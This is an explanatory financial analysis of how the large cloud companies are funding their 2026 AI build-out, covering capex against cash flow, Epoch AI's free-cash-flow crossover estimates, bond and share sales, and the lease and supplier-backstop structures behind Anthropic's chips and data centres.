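Higher prices can also raise a capital budget without adding any computing capacity. FactSet attributes part of the increase in guidance to more expensive components, especially memory chips. It expects the hyperscalers' spending on processors and servers to reach $380 billion in 2026, about double the 2025 level, partly because of inflation. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Hood also mentioned higher memory and storage costs when she explained Microsoft's spending. An 84% rise in capex therefore doesn't mean that the four companies ordered 84% more computing hardware of the same quality.

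Microsoft has also shifted its budget toward short-lived assets, mainly processors. They made up about 75% of its third-quarter capex, compared with half of capex a year earlier. FactSet argues that this kind of shift makes budgets harder to wind down, since a growing share of the money only replaces old equipment. But a company can stop ordering servers within months, whereas a half-finished building is worth little until it is completed. The shift therefore probably makes it easier to cut spending suddenly but more painful to keep it low.

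### How earlier forecasts turned out

Capex forecasts have mostly been too low. The Next Web, citing figures compiled by Reuters, reports that analysts' consensus forecast for 2026 AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. If the consensus covers roughly the same companies as Fitzgerald's table, around two-thirds of the increase came from analysts raising their forecasts to match plans that the companies announced within weeks of the January forecast.

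The companies have forecast their spending more accurately for the current year than for the next. In October 2025 Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, and it spent $128 billion. It said only that the amount should increase in 2026. Its current guidance for 2026 is 72% above the 2025 figure.

Forecasts for later years have risen even more. In July, FactSet's estimates had the five hyperscalers spending more than $900 billion a year by fiscal 2028. In October, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported a Visible Alpha consensus of $1.2 trillion for 2027. FactSet counts only cash capex, but its exclusion of finance leases is unlikely to explain why the October figure is a third higher and for a year earlier.

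Microsoft's third quarter is a recent exception. The company spent $45.2 billion, although it had forecast more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

All of these forecasts were made during a boom, when cloud companies had more demand than they had capacity to meet. Analysts whose forecasts had been too low every year would still be too low in the last year before a crash, so the record is weak evidence about 2027 and 2028. It does show that companies have been willing to exceed their plans, and that each time they did, forecasts of their free cash flow turned out too high.

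### When capex overtakes operating cash flow

Epoch AI's June estimate that the hyperscalers would use up their free cash flow by the third quarter of 2026 is based on trends in operating cash flow and cash capex at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI took the figures from the companies' filings with the US securities regulator and fitted an exponential curve to each series, from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year, compared with 70% for capex.

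If both rates continue, the ratio of the two changes by a constant factor each year:

capex ÷ operating cash flow after *t* years = ratio now × (1.70 ÷ 1.23)^*t* = ratio now × 1.38^*t*

The companies have no free cash flow left when the ratio of capex to operating cash flow reaches 100%. The ratio is 72% a year earlier and 138% a year later. A 10% error in the starting ratio moves the date of reaching 100% by only about three and a half months.

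Suppose capex and operating cash flow are both $700 billion in 2026, roughly the scale of the four largest companies. At the same growth rates, capex would reach $1.19 trillion in 2027 and operating cash flow would reach $861 billion, so the companies would need about $330 billion from other sources. If capex rose only to $1 trillion, they would need about $140 billion.

In Epoch AI's tests, starting the cash-flow fit anywhere from early 2022 to the second quarter of 2023 puts the crossover between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects much of its cash around the holidays. Epoch AI doesn't present the curves as a full forecast, and its method doesn't account for the possibility that the new data centers speed up operating cash flow growth.

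The Next Web reported in July that analysts expected the five companies' capex to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their operating cash flow by about $340 billion, or $1.57 of extra capex for every extra dollar of cash. The October consensus forecast was for capex to rise by nearly $800 billion over the same two years. If that forecast covers the same companies and the cash flow forecast hasn't changed since July, the ratio would now be about $2.30 to $1.

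### The third-quarter accounts

Epoch AI also gave a crossover date for each company, and the accounts published since then allow a first check:

| Company | Crossover on Epoch AI's trends | What the company has reported |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already past by June 2026 | capex was 174% of operating cash flow in fiscal 2026 |
| Amazon | about mid-2026 | free cash flow of −$42.4 billion in the year to September |
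| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | negative in the second and third quarters of 2026 |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | still positive |

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative about three quarters earlier than its trend implied, and Meta's about a year earlier. Amazon's turned negative about when its trend implied. Its total over the previous twelve months was $11.2 billion at the end of 2025 and $1.2 billion in March, before it turned negative. Amazon's operating cash flow grew 29% in the year to September, faster than Epoch AI's average for the group, so it didn't cause the decline.

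The combined date also held up. Fitzgerald's twelve-month total for the four companies' free cash flow fell from $150.6 billion in June to $62.4 billion in September, and it had been $209.1 billion a year earlier. Because each new quarter replaces the same quarter of the previous year, the $88 billion drop means that the four companies had that much less free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025.

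The companies' combined free cash flow averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025. If the third quarter of 2025 was about average, the figure a year later was roughly −$36 billion. It could have stayed positive only if the third quarter of 2025 had brought in more than 40% of that year's total, which is hard to believe. Including Oracle would lower the figure further. Free cash flow turned negative on schedule, and the companies were probably about half a year further along the trend than Epoch AI's curves implied.

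### One-off payments and the trend at Alphabet

Alphabet used cash quickly during the quarter partly because of payments that won't recur. It paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put another $3.2 billion into inventory. Without those two payments, its free cash flow would have been −$0.7 billion instead of −$9.1 billion.

A wider adjustment gives a better view of the trend. A company's working capital is roughly the money tied up in unsold stock and unpaid customer bills, less what the company itself owes to suppliers and others. It can move by billions from one quarter to the next. The following figures, in billions of dollars, come from Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, with the first row worked out from the others:

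| Alphabet | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations before working capital | 44.6 | 59.7 |
| Change in working capital | +3.8 | −17.4 |
| Operating cash flow | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Capex | 24.0 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow | 24.5 | −9.1 |

Before working capital, Alphabet's operations produced 34% more cash than a year earlier, enough to cover its capex with about $8 billion to spare. A year earlier the same calculation left about $21 billion. (The fine is presumably part of the $17.4 billion, because Alphabet had set the money aside in earlier years.)

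The one-off payments turned a small surplus into a deficit, but the surplus was already disappearing. Alphabet plans capital spending of $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, more than the $59.7 billion its operations produced in the third quarter before changes in working capital. Unless holiday advertising brings in much more cash, free cash flow will be negative again even without a fine. This means that, excluding one-off payments, capital spending overtakes operating cash flow around the end of 2026, close to Epoch AI's date.

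Alphabet's inventory is harder to classify. It grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, apparently because Google now builds TPU systems to sell. Alphabet gets that cash back when customers pay, but the inventory will keep growing if the business does.

Meta's case is less clear. It booked a $10 billion legal settlement in the third quarter but will pay the states over about ten years, so the charge reduced its profit by much more than its cash. Even a payment of a little over $2 billion that quarter would account for the whole deficit. But Meta's free cash flow had fallen from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $0.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, before the settlement. A judge has also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate privacy case. Meta plans to appeal, but if it loses, the payment will equal 42% to 51% of its planned fourth-quarter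 capex.

Microsoft is in a much stronger position. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between Microsoft and rivals that depend more on capital markets. Microsoft has used finance leases more than the others, which makes its free cash flow look stronger because it pays little cash when it signs them. In the third quarter, its cash purchases grew faster than its total capex, partly because leases made up a smaller share of the total, but its free cash flow stayed positive.

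### Why profits keep rising

Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% in the same quarter that its free cash flow turned negative, at −$9.1 billion. It paid $51.4 billion for property and equipment but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from profit, mostly on assets bought in earlier years.

The rest of the cost reduces profits later, through depreciation. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it depreciates over six years, and 35% goes on data centers, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years. If the data centers are depreciated over 20 years, $200 billion of capex adds about $25 billion a year to depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation is now about $33 billion a year, so the 2026 purchases alone would raise it by three-quarters once everything is in use, before subtracting old equipment that is retired or fully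 depreciated. Profits can keep rising only if the new equipment brings in more than the depreciation it adds.

Amazon's operating margin reached a record 13.9% in the third quarter, while its free cash flow over twelve months was deeply negative. Its net income has diverged even further from its cash flow. In the second quarter Amazon reported net income of $62.6 billion, helped by $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains that came mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon can't use the higher valuation of its Anthropic stake to buy chips unless it sells some of the stake or borrows against it.

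### What cutting buybacks can still release

Companies with spare cash often return it to shareholders by buying back their own shares. Cutting buybacks or dividends reduces the amount a company has to raise from outside, but it doesn't improve free cash flow, which is measured before both.

Alphabet has already used this option, buying back no stock in the third quarter and selling bonds and new shares instead. Microsoft could still cut its payouts. Its *FY27 Q1* shows $10.2 billion in dividends and buybacks for the quarter, or about $41 billion a year. Stopping both completely, which its shareholders would strongly oppose, would save 5% to 6% of the four companies' planned capex for 2026. With capex rising 70% a year, that would pay for a little over one month of growth.

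Microsoft can already pay for its data centers from its own cash, so stopping its dividend would also save money where it isn't needed. Microsoft has no reason to do that to help Alphabet or Amazon build more. Those two companies can draw on their cash reserves for a while, but to keep raising capex at this rate they will need to borrow, lease data centers or issue new shares.

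## Bonds and share sales by the large technology companies

Until recently the hyperscalers borrowed little. They sold $20 billion of US bonds in 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Over the same period their share of new US investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, rose from 2% to 11%.

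### How a highly rated company sells a bond

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to somebody else. Meta's first sale of bonds in euros, on November 4, followed the usual steps. Its banks offered six bonds, the longest due in 2065, and first told investors to expect credit spreads of about 1.4 percentage points on the shortest and 3.7 on the longest. A credit spread is the yield above a benchmark, which in euros is usually a swap rate rather than a government bond's yield. Investors placed orders for €53 billion, a record for a European corporate bond sale. Meta could therefore cut the spreads to 1.03 and 3.33 points and still sell the full €9 billion, according to *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026).

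Most buyers get only part of their order, and those who want more can buy from other investors once trading starts. If the price then rises, the first buyers make a quick profit and the company could have borrowed more cheaply. If it falls, the first buyers would have done better to wait.

A company with bonds already in the market usually has to pay a slightly higher yield on a new one. If its old ten-year bond yields 0.8 percentage points more than US Treasury bonds, and investors will buy a new one only at 0.9, the extra 0.1 is the new-issue concession. A large concession pushes down the price of the old bonds, because investors can earn more from the same borrower by buying the new ones.

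The size of the order book is a poor guide to demand, partly because investors often ask for more than they want. In April they ordered $96 billion of bonds in a $25 billion sale by Meta, 3.8 times the amount on offer. In November orders for a $15 billion Meta sale peaked at $58 billion, or 3.9 times. But demand held up only because Meta paid more. 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026) puts the spread on the longest November bond at 2.2 percentage points, nearly 0.9 more than in April.

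The hyperscalers also borrow for unusually long periods. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026) finds that 41% of their recent borrowing runs for more than 15 years, compared with 16% for a broad index of US corporate bonds. Amazon has sold dollar bonds due in 2076, and Alphabet has sold a 100-year sterling bond. TwentyFour considers this a natural match for long-lived data centers, but most of the money goes to servers, which don't last as long as the buildings. Repayment in 2076 therefore depends on Amazon's future business rather than on the chips it buys this year.

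### Borrowing in 2026 and the forecast for 2027

The table shows amounts in billions of dollars. It combines figures from Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, with November sales that appear to be missing from them.

| Company | Dollar bonds | Other currencies | Further November sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | 36 | – | 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | 35 | 7 | 87 |
| Meta | 25 | – | 25 | 50 |
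| Oracle | 25 | – | 10 | 35 |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | 0 |
| Total | 158 | 71 | 42 | 271 |

The November entry for Alphabet covers its €6 billion sale but not its first bonds in Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. Those bonds drew about $5 billion of early orders, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026).

Other counts differ because they cover different companies and currencies. The Wall Street Journal's figures include Nvidia and SpaceX but leave out Microsoft. By that count, the group sold $17 billion of bonds worldwide in 2024, $108 billion in 2025 and $244 billion by mid-July 2026, according to 许 in *美AI巨头发债2440亿较去年翻倍，债市喊撑不住了*.

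Goldman Sachs expects the hyperscalers to sell a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than it estimates for 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). That implies about $262 billion for 2026, which the companies have probably already passed. The 2027 forecast doesn't subtract repayments, so some of the money will only replace old debt. Earlier forecasts were too low. LPL Financial's *AI's New Frontier* (2026) cited projections of $130 billion to $150 billion for 2026. Although those covered only US bonds and subtracted repayments, dollar sales have reached $183 billion.

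### Where lenders have asked for more

In June and July, Nvidia, SpaceX and Amazon each sold $25 billion of bonds within a few weeks. Investors had expected heavy borrowing, but not that much. In a single week, the spread on Alphabet's ten-year bonds widened by 0.12 percentage points and the spread on Meta's by 0.16, while the investment-grade average rose by only 0.02, according to 许. The spread on SpaceX's new ten-year bonds widened by almost half a point within weeks. A ten-year bond loses roughly 7% to 8% of its price for each point that its yield rises, so the first buyers lost nearly 4% if Treasury yields stayed the same.

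Amazon's July sale also drew the weakest orders of the large sales. Investors ordered 2.5 times the 30-year bonds on offer, below the market average of about three. The bank BNY wrote in a research note, quoted by BNN Bloomberg, that Alphabet had to offer a large concession to complete its August sale. TwentyFour Asset Management reports orders of 4.6 times the 30-year bonds on offer in a recent Alphabet sale, probably the same one. Large concessions often attract large orders.

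By November lenders were clearly distinguishing between companies. Spreads on Meta's euro bonds were 1.4 to 1.5 times as wide as those on Alphabet bonds of similar maturity. Five days earlier, S&P had changed its outlook on Meta's rating to negative, and Alphabet has higher ratings than Meta.

Oracle pays much more than either. On November 2 it sold $10 billion of notes at rates from 7% for three years to 8.65% for 20 years, with an average of about 7.8%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). TwentyFour puts the yield on 30-year Treasuries at about 5.25%. If 20-year Treasuries yielded the same, the spread on Oracle's 20-year notes was about 3.4 percentage points. Their 8.65% rate is slightly above the 8.5% that lenders without a backstop charged on debt for Anthropic's chips.

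Oracle sold $10 billion of new shares the same day. Less than a week earlier, it had promised to raise no more than $20 billion from capital markets, apart from refinancing, during its fiscal 2027 to 2030 investment period. The day's sales used up that entire amount. The total matches a plan from June, so the limit may not mean that investors had refused to provide more. *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (South, 2026) reports that Oracle's finance chief expected in June to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, including a $20 billion share program. Oracle finished that program in its first quarter and raised the rest through the November sales.

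Oracle's promise to raise nothing more until after fiscal 2030 is new. In the meantime, it expects supplier credit, customer prepayments and customer-provided hardware to ease its cash needs. If Oracle keeps the promise, it will be the first hyperscaler to accept a limit on outside money, though it could probably drop the limit as easily as any other guidance.

Investors disagree about why spreads have widened. Fund managers who spoke to Reuters blamed the volume and unpredictability of the borrowing and weren't worried about default. Slok, the Apollo economist, thinks lenders are reassessing the companies themselves. He points out that insurance against a hyperscaler's default has become more expensive while similar insurance on banks hasn't, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. That evidence isn't conclusive, because investors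 may also buy the insurance when they own too many hyperscaler bonds. If oversupply is the cause, spreads should narrow once the companies borrow less, but if Slok is right, they'll narrow only when the new data centers earn enough.

### Calm in the rest of the market

The average investment-grade spread is still less than 0.8 percentage points, according to Brill, head of North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco. US companies sold $1.9 trillion of bonds in the first eight months of 2026, 30% more than a year earlier, without pushing that average up. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that drug companies and insurers had financed acquisitions with little or no concession because many buyers preferred to lend outside the AI boom.

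Brill also argues that the hyperscalers' earnings have nearly kept up with their debt. Since the end of 2024, their debt has risen by $365 billion and their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) by $323 billion. That is about $1.13 of new debt for each new dollar of yearly earnings, which raises their leverage, but from a very low level. Most hyperscalers have total debt of only 0.4 to 0.7 times their yearly earnings, compared with just under three times for the average investment-grade company, according to M&G Investments figures cited by Quartz (2026).

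The comparison makes companies that buy a lot of chips look better able to carry debt than they are. EBITDA excludes capex and depreciation, and a company whose capex exceeds its operating cash flow can't repay debt from earnings unless it spends less. The $365 billion also excludes much of the debt that special-purpose companies have raised to build the hyperscalers' data centers.

### Why a higher rate seldom stops a strong borrower

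An extra half a percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt costs $500 million a year. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion on capex in 2026, so the extra interest would equal 0.25% of that budget. Even if every bond in Meta's $15 billion November sale had cost 0.9 points more than in April, the difference would be $135 million a year, or about 0.1% of Meta's capex. Higher spreads also don't change the interest on fixed-rate bonds that a company has already sold.

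TwentyFour Asset Management calls the hyperscalers "not price sensitive issuers". Its data show spreads widening by about 0.3 percentage points this year, with no effect on the companies' borrowing. It compares their borrowing costs of 5.5% to 7% with an average return on invested capital of 17.75% over 20 years. But that average comes mostly from years when these companies sold software and advertising with few physical assets, and the next data center may earn much less. If managers expected it to return 8%, a two-point rise in borrowing costs would matter a great deal.

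John Queen, a fund manager at Capital Group, doubts that managers are thinking about returns anywhere near that low. He asks whether a company that expects AI investments to return 30% or more would care about paying another half or full percentage point of interest on its debt. If it doesn't care, lenders can raise its interest rate repeatedly without reducing the amount it borrows.

### Limits on how much lenders will hold

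Many funds cap the share of their money that goes to one company. A $10 billion fund with a limit of 2% per borrower can't add to its Amazon bonds once it holds $200 million of them, whatever interest rate Amazon offers. It can sell old Amazon bonds to make room for new ones, but another investor then has to buy the old ones. Funds can change these limits, and the volume of AI debt has prompted some managers to reconsider theirs.

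Lenders in small bond markets quickly reach their limits for any one borrower. Amazon's first bond sale in Canadian dollars raised C$14 billion in June, a few weeks after Alphabet raised C$8.5 billion. By July the two companies accounted for around 3% of investment-grade corporate bonds in that market and more than 4% in Swiss francs, according to Aviva Investors (2026). This gives them a reason to keep borrowing in new markets, as Alphabet did in Hong Kong and Singapore, though few of the remaining markets are large.

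Bond indexes have the opposite effect at first. An index usually weights companies by how much debt they have, so funds that track it have to hold more of a company's bonds as its share of the debt grows. The combined weight of Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle in a leading US index nearly doubled in the year to April, from 2.2% to 4.1%, according to South. Managers who choose their own bonds are under some of the same pressure, because investors compare them with the index, and those who avoid hyperscaler bonds fall behind if the bonds recover. But a fund's limit on one borrower doesn't rise with the index, so a company that keeps borrowing can reach an index weight above what some funds are allowed to hold.

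According to The Wealth Advisor, J.P. Morgan analysts estimated in late 2025 that AI data-center debt could exceed 20% of the US investment-grade market by 2030. They expected the market to absorb $1.5 trillion of this debt in five years, or $300 billion a year. Investors who also own technology shares may reach the limit of how much they will hold sooner. Baynes (2026), a strategist at Vanguard, warns that disappointing returns from AI could hurt their bonds and shares at the same time.

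Credit ratings also limit borrowing, because many insurers and pension funds must hold mostly investment-grade bonds. S&P rates Meta AA-, seven steps above junk, so S&P's negative outlook doesn't immediately threaten the company's access to funding. But lenders don't wait for the agencies to act, and in mid-2026 Meta's longer bonds already traded like those of many companies rated BBB, near the bottom of investment grade, according to Aviva Investors.

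Lenders may also hold back because they expect a better offer. Travis King of Voya Investment Management told the Wall Street Journal that everyone knows more bonds are coming and wants to leave room for the next sale. Waiting was sensible after SpaceX's bonds fell. It also encourages more waiting, because borrowers have to offer larger concessions when more lenders hold back.

So far these limits have raised the cost of capital without shutting anyone out of the market. Meta borrowed about $25 billion in two days in November, and Oracle sold everything it offered. According to a Bloomberg analysis cited in *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026), Meta's yields were hard to ignore even for investors wary of AI. One sign of rationing would be a hyperscaler cutting the size of a bond sale because too few lenders would buy at any reasonable price.

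### Selling shares instead

In June Alphabet announced that it would raise up to $84.75 billion by selling shares, one of the largest offerings ever. South lists two classes of Alphabet's stock and mandatory convertible preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend for a few years and then turn into ordinary stock. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built, also bought $10 billion in a private deal. In the summer, about half of the $84.75 billion could still be raised through an at-the-market program, in which a company sells new shares gradually at the current price.

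A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, but the sale dilutes existing owners. Suppose a company with 100 shares earns $100 a year, or $1 a share, and sells ten new shares at $25 each. It raises $250, and its original owners now have a claim on 91% of the profit. If the new money earns nothing, profit per share drops to 91 cents. To keep profit per share at $1, the company has to earn $10 a year on the $250, a 4% return.

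The break-even return is the profit per share divided by the share price. Meta's shares traded at 23 times earnings in early November, so its break-even return was about 4.3%, below the 5.3% average rate on its euro bonds. This measure understates the cost of issuing shares, because investors who pay 23 times earnings expect profit to grow, and they will share in that growth indefinitely. A company that has to sell at a discount must also issue more shares to raise the same amount. Oracle issued 86 million shares at $116 to raise $10 billion, but would have needed only about 77 million at the last closing price before the announcement.

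A share sale can help bondholders, because shareholders bear losses first and the money could replace borrowing. But Alphabet's plan to sell shares gave the bond market little relief in June, because investors read it as a sign that the company would spend even more on AI and borrow just as much, according to 许. Later events supported this reading, as Alphabet raised its capex guidance by $15 billion in July and sold more bonds in August and November.

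Meta followed in October with $35 billion of share offerings and outlined up to $60 billion more in nonvoting shares from early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). The whole plan is worth about 7% of the company's market value. Of the first $35 billion, $22.5 billion was ordinary stock offered through forward sales, which let Meta deliver the shares and collect the cash later. Meta was selling bonds again eight days after it launched the offerings.

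### Invesco's forecast for 2027

Invesco expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029, as capex growth slows and operating cash flow rises. Brill also cites a projection that the companies' EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029. If all this happens, their need to borrow could start to fall in 2028.

Invesco has a stake in the outcome because it manages portfolios that may hold these bonds, and a reassuring forecast supports their price. But Brill says Invesco is keeping cash to buy more as bonds get cheaper, so it would also gain from wider spreads. Goldman Sachs, the source of the $420 billion forecast, earns fees from arranging bond sales.

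If the five companies' operating cash flow is $730 billion in 2026 and grows 30% a year, in line with the projection for EBITDA, it would reach about $950 billion in 2027. The forecast deficit of $200 billion would then imply capex of $1.15 trillion, close to analysts' forecasts of $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion. In 2028 operating cash flow would rise by another $285 billion, so the deficit would shrink only if capex rose by less than that, or under 25%.

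The first test comes early in 2027, when the companies give their capex guidance for the year. Guidance well above $1.15 trillion would suggest a larger deficit unless cash flow also grew faster. If operating cash flow grew 23% a year, the rate in Epoch AI's data up to early 2026, the deficit would be about $250 billion instead of $200 billion, even with no change in capex. The forecast that 2027 will be the low point would be wrong if capex rose by more than cash flow in 2028. A smaller deficit than Invesco expects could mean either that the companies were earning more or that lenders had forced them to spend less. Canceled bond sales and sharply wider spreads would suggest that lenders were the cause.

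If capex instead started level with operating cash flow in 2026 and kept growing 70% a year, the deficit would reach about $880 billion in 2028, even if cash flow grew 30% a year. That is over 40% of annual US investment-grade bond issuance at the 2026 pace. At that scale, fund limits would matter far more than half a point of interest. Invesco forecasts no such deficit because it assumes that capex growth will slow sharply. The industry's computing capacity would then also grow more slowly, unless chips improved much faster.

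## Leases, special-purpose companies and supplier guarantees

A developer can also get chips and buildings by signing a long lease and letting another company borrow against the rent. This suits Anthropic, whose record is too short for it to borrow tens of billions of dollars cheaply. Meta uses leases too, although it can borrow on its own credit.

### How rent turns into a loan

A special-purpose company repays its lenders from the rent it collects. If the rent is the same every year, the most it can borrow is roughly

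loan = yearly rent × (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*)) ÷ *r*

where *r* is the interest rate and *n* is the number of years it has to repay. At 7.75%, rent of $100 million a year supports a loan of about $679 million over ten years, but only $402 million over five. The real loan would be smaller, because lenders want the rent to exceed the loan payments by some margin.

Putting the lease, the asset and the debt in one company shows lenders exactly which payments and collateral they can claim. They still have to judge the risk that the tenant will stop paying rent within several years. A backstop from Broadcom or Google reduces that risk because, as Epoch AI points out, both have longer track records and more varied income than Anthropic.

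### The $34.5 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips

AI XPV Platform, which leases the TPU racks to Anthropic, has three classes of debt:

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above Treasuries | before B | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | last | no |

*Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) reports that the backstop let the A1 and A2 debt get investment-grade ratings.

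Lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment they could seize. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. Broadcom's exposure also grows as racks arrive and then shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent. Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts the maximum at $29 billion.

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and the B lenders get only what is left. If the proceeds don't fully repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom covers the shortfall, up to its maximum. The table shows the losses, in billions of dollars, if the whole $34.5 billion were outstanding at the time of default. This is a simplification, because Anthropic will have paid off some of the early debt before the last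 racks arrive.

| Racks sell for | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 29 | 1 |

The B lenders lose all their money before Broadcom pays anything, so their $4.5 billion also protects Broadcom. The A1 and A2 lenders lose money only if the racks are almost worthless or Broadcom can't pay.

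The B lenders charge 2.75 points more than the A2 lenders, which on $24 billion comes to $660 million of interest in the first year. Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's backstop to investors, because the B lenders would want a higher rate even if there were no backstop. Suppose Broadcom had promised nothing and the racks sold for $23 billion, leaving a loss of $11.5 billion. The B lenders would lose everything, while the A1 and A2 lenders would lose $7 billion, or 23% of their money.

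### Five data centers with Google's support

Fluidstack will rent the buildings from five project companies, which have raised about $15.2 billion of debt. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Site | Developer | Computing capacity | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
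| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

Lenders supplied about 60% more per megawatt at River Bend and Meridian Arc than at the other three sites. The buildings at those two sites may cost more, or their developers may have put in less of their own money. Spreading the program over five developers let Anthropic and Fluidstack build at all five sites at once and use grid connections and permits the developers already had.

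The project companies borrowed before construction began, and Fluidstack pays rent only as each building is delivered. The lenders therefore risk both that a building is never finished and that the tenant doesn't pay. At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has promised to fund completion, and Google's support starts only when the lease does. If Fluidstack then defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for this support.

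The Lake Mariner debt pays 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 debt on Anthropic's chips, even though Google's parent has stronger credit than Broadcom. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support. Repaying the $3.2 billion at 7.75% over the ten years of Fluidstack's initial lease would take about $470 million a year. Anthropic's lease on the racks lasts only five years, so the building's lenders also depend on somebody wanting the space after that.

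Meta has a similar arrangement for data centers in Louisiana and Texas. According to Fitzgerald, it owns 20% of the projects and has agreed to invest 20% of their expected $41 billion cost. It will pay rent on the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. The other 80% of the cost, $32.8 billion, is not included in Meta's capex, though it equals almost a quarter of the company's capex guidance for 2026. Fitzgerald doesn't know whether Meta's reported capex includes its own 20%.

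### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Broadcom and Google pay under these guarantees only if a tenant defaults. A supplier can also fund a customer directly, by lending to it or buying its shares. Critics call this circular financing, because the customer spends some of the money on the supplier's products.

In the best-known example, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent in September 2025 for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems (Tech Times, *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026). The full investment would have come to $10 billion per gigawatt, at least a fifth of the cost by Jensen Huang's estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI would still have needed outside money for most of the rest.

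Nvidia soon warned in a securities filing that it might never sign a final agreement on the plan, and talks had stalled by late January 2026. In February, Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares, a purchase that didn't depend on how many systems OpenAI installed. Huang said in March that the $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards", partly because OpenAI was preparing to list its shares.

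Broadcom has gone further than guarantees and agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The notes could finance about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion TPU lease, and Broadcom can name another lender to provide the money. Anthropic has warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates potential conflicts of interest, which could affect Anthropic's access to computing.

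Competition between chip companies is one reason for these offers. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was committing so much of its balance sheet that Broadcom had to do the same. In *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, Campbell and Pau call the first backstop risky.

Chip sales are weaker evidence of demand for computing when the seller has helped pay for them or accepted the risk that the buyer won't pay. The demand can still be real. Anthropic has paying customers, and manufacturers in many industries lend to their buyers. If the buyer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and that buyer's future orders.

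### Can suppliers guarantee much more?

Epoch AI's view that financing is unlikely to be the limit in the near term depends partly on what happens after these first deals. Epoch argues that developers with much higher revenue should be able to finance much larger projects, and that a record of payments will bring in more lenders.

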